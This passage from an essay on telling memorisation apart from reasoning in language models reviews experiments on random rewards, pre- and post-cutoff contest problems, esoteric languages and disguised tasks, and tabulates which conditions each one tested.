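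In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of informative or uninformative signals with familiar or unfamiliar problems, though the signals were rewards during training. The familiar problems came from MATH-500, a public set of mathematics questions. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, but it completed none in a newer test. The unfamiliar problems were long arithmetic expressions that software generated at random.

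Correct rewards improved the model on both kinds of problem. Random rewards also raised its score on MATH-500, but did not reliably improve it on the new arithmetic. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. However, some of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the answer format, and the arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than familiarity. Still, the experiment shows that a model can seem to learn from an uninformative signal if researchers test it only on familiar problems.

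### Which cells remain empty

Other experiments, run for different purposes, include parts of this design. Jain and colleagues tested models on contest problems from before and after the models' cutoffs, both in one attempt and after one repair. DeepSeek's scores fell on the later problems in both conditions, so one round of feedback did not remove the drop. But the study had no second attempt without feedback, so GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 24.5% to 36.9% on medium problems after one repair includes whatever a simple retry would have added.

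Sharma and Chopra tested one-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and feedback in esoteric languages, but only the two kinds of prompt in Python and JavaScript. Scores in Python and JavaScript were already 98.8% to 100%, so feedback could have added almost nothing, and measuring its effect in those languages would require harder problems. Their comparison also measures fluency in a language rather than memory of particular tasks.

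The next table shows which scores each experiment reports. For the Kaggle agent, the blind column refers to several complete runs.

| Experiment | Familiar: one-shot | Familiar: blind | Familiar: feedback | Unfamiliar: one-shot | Unfamiliar: blind | Unfamiliar: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models on MBPP+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Contest problems before and after a cutoff | Yes | – | One repair | Yes | – | One repair |
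| Python and esoteric languages | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disguised repositories | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Disguised Kaggle competitions | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |

None of these experiments reports blind attempts on both versions, so none can measure the interaction. The Kaggle study came close, because Chan and colleagues ran the agent ten times on the disguised descriptions and so already had the data to calculate its success over several runs. For disguised repositories, there are no one-shot or blind results for either version. It is therefore unknown whether agents would have lost more or less than 6 to 14 points to the disguise without feedback.
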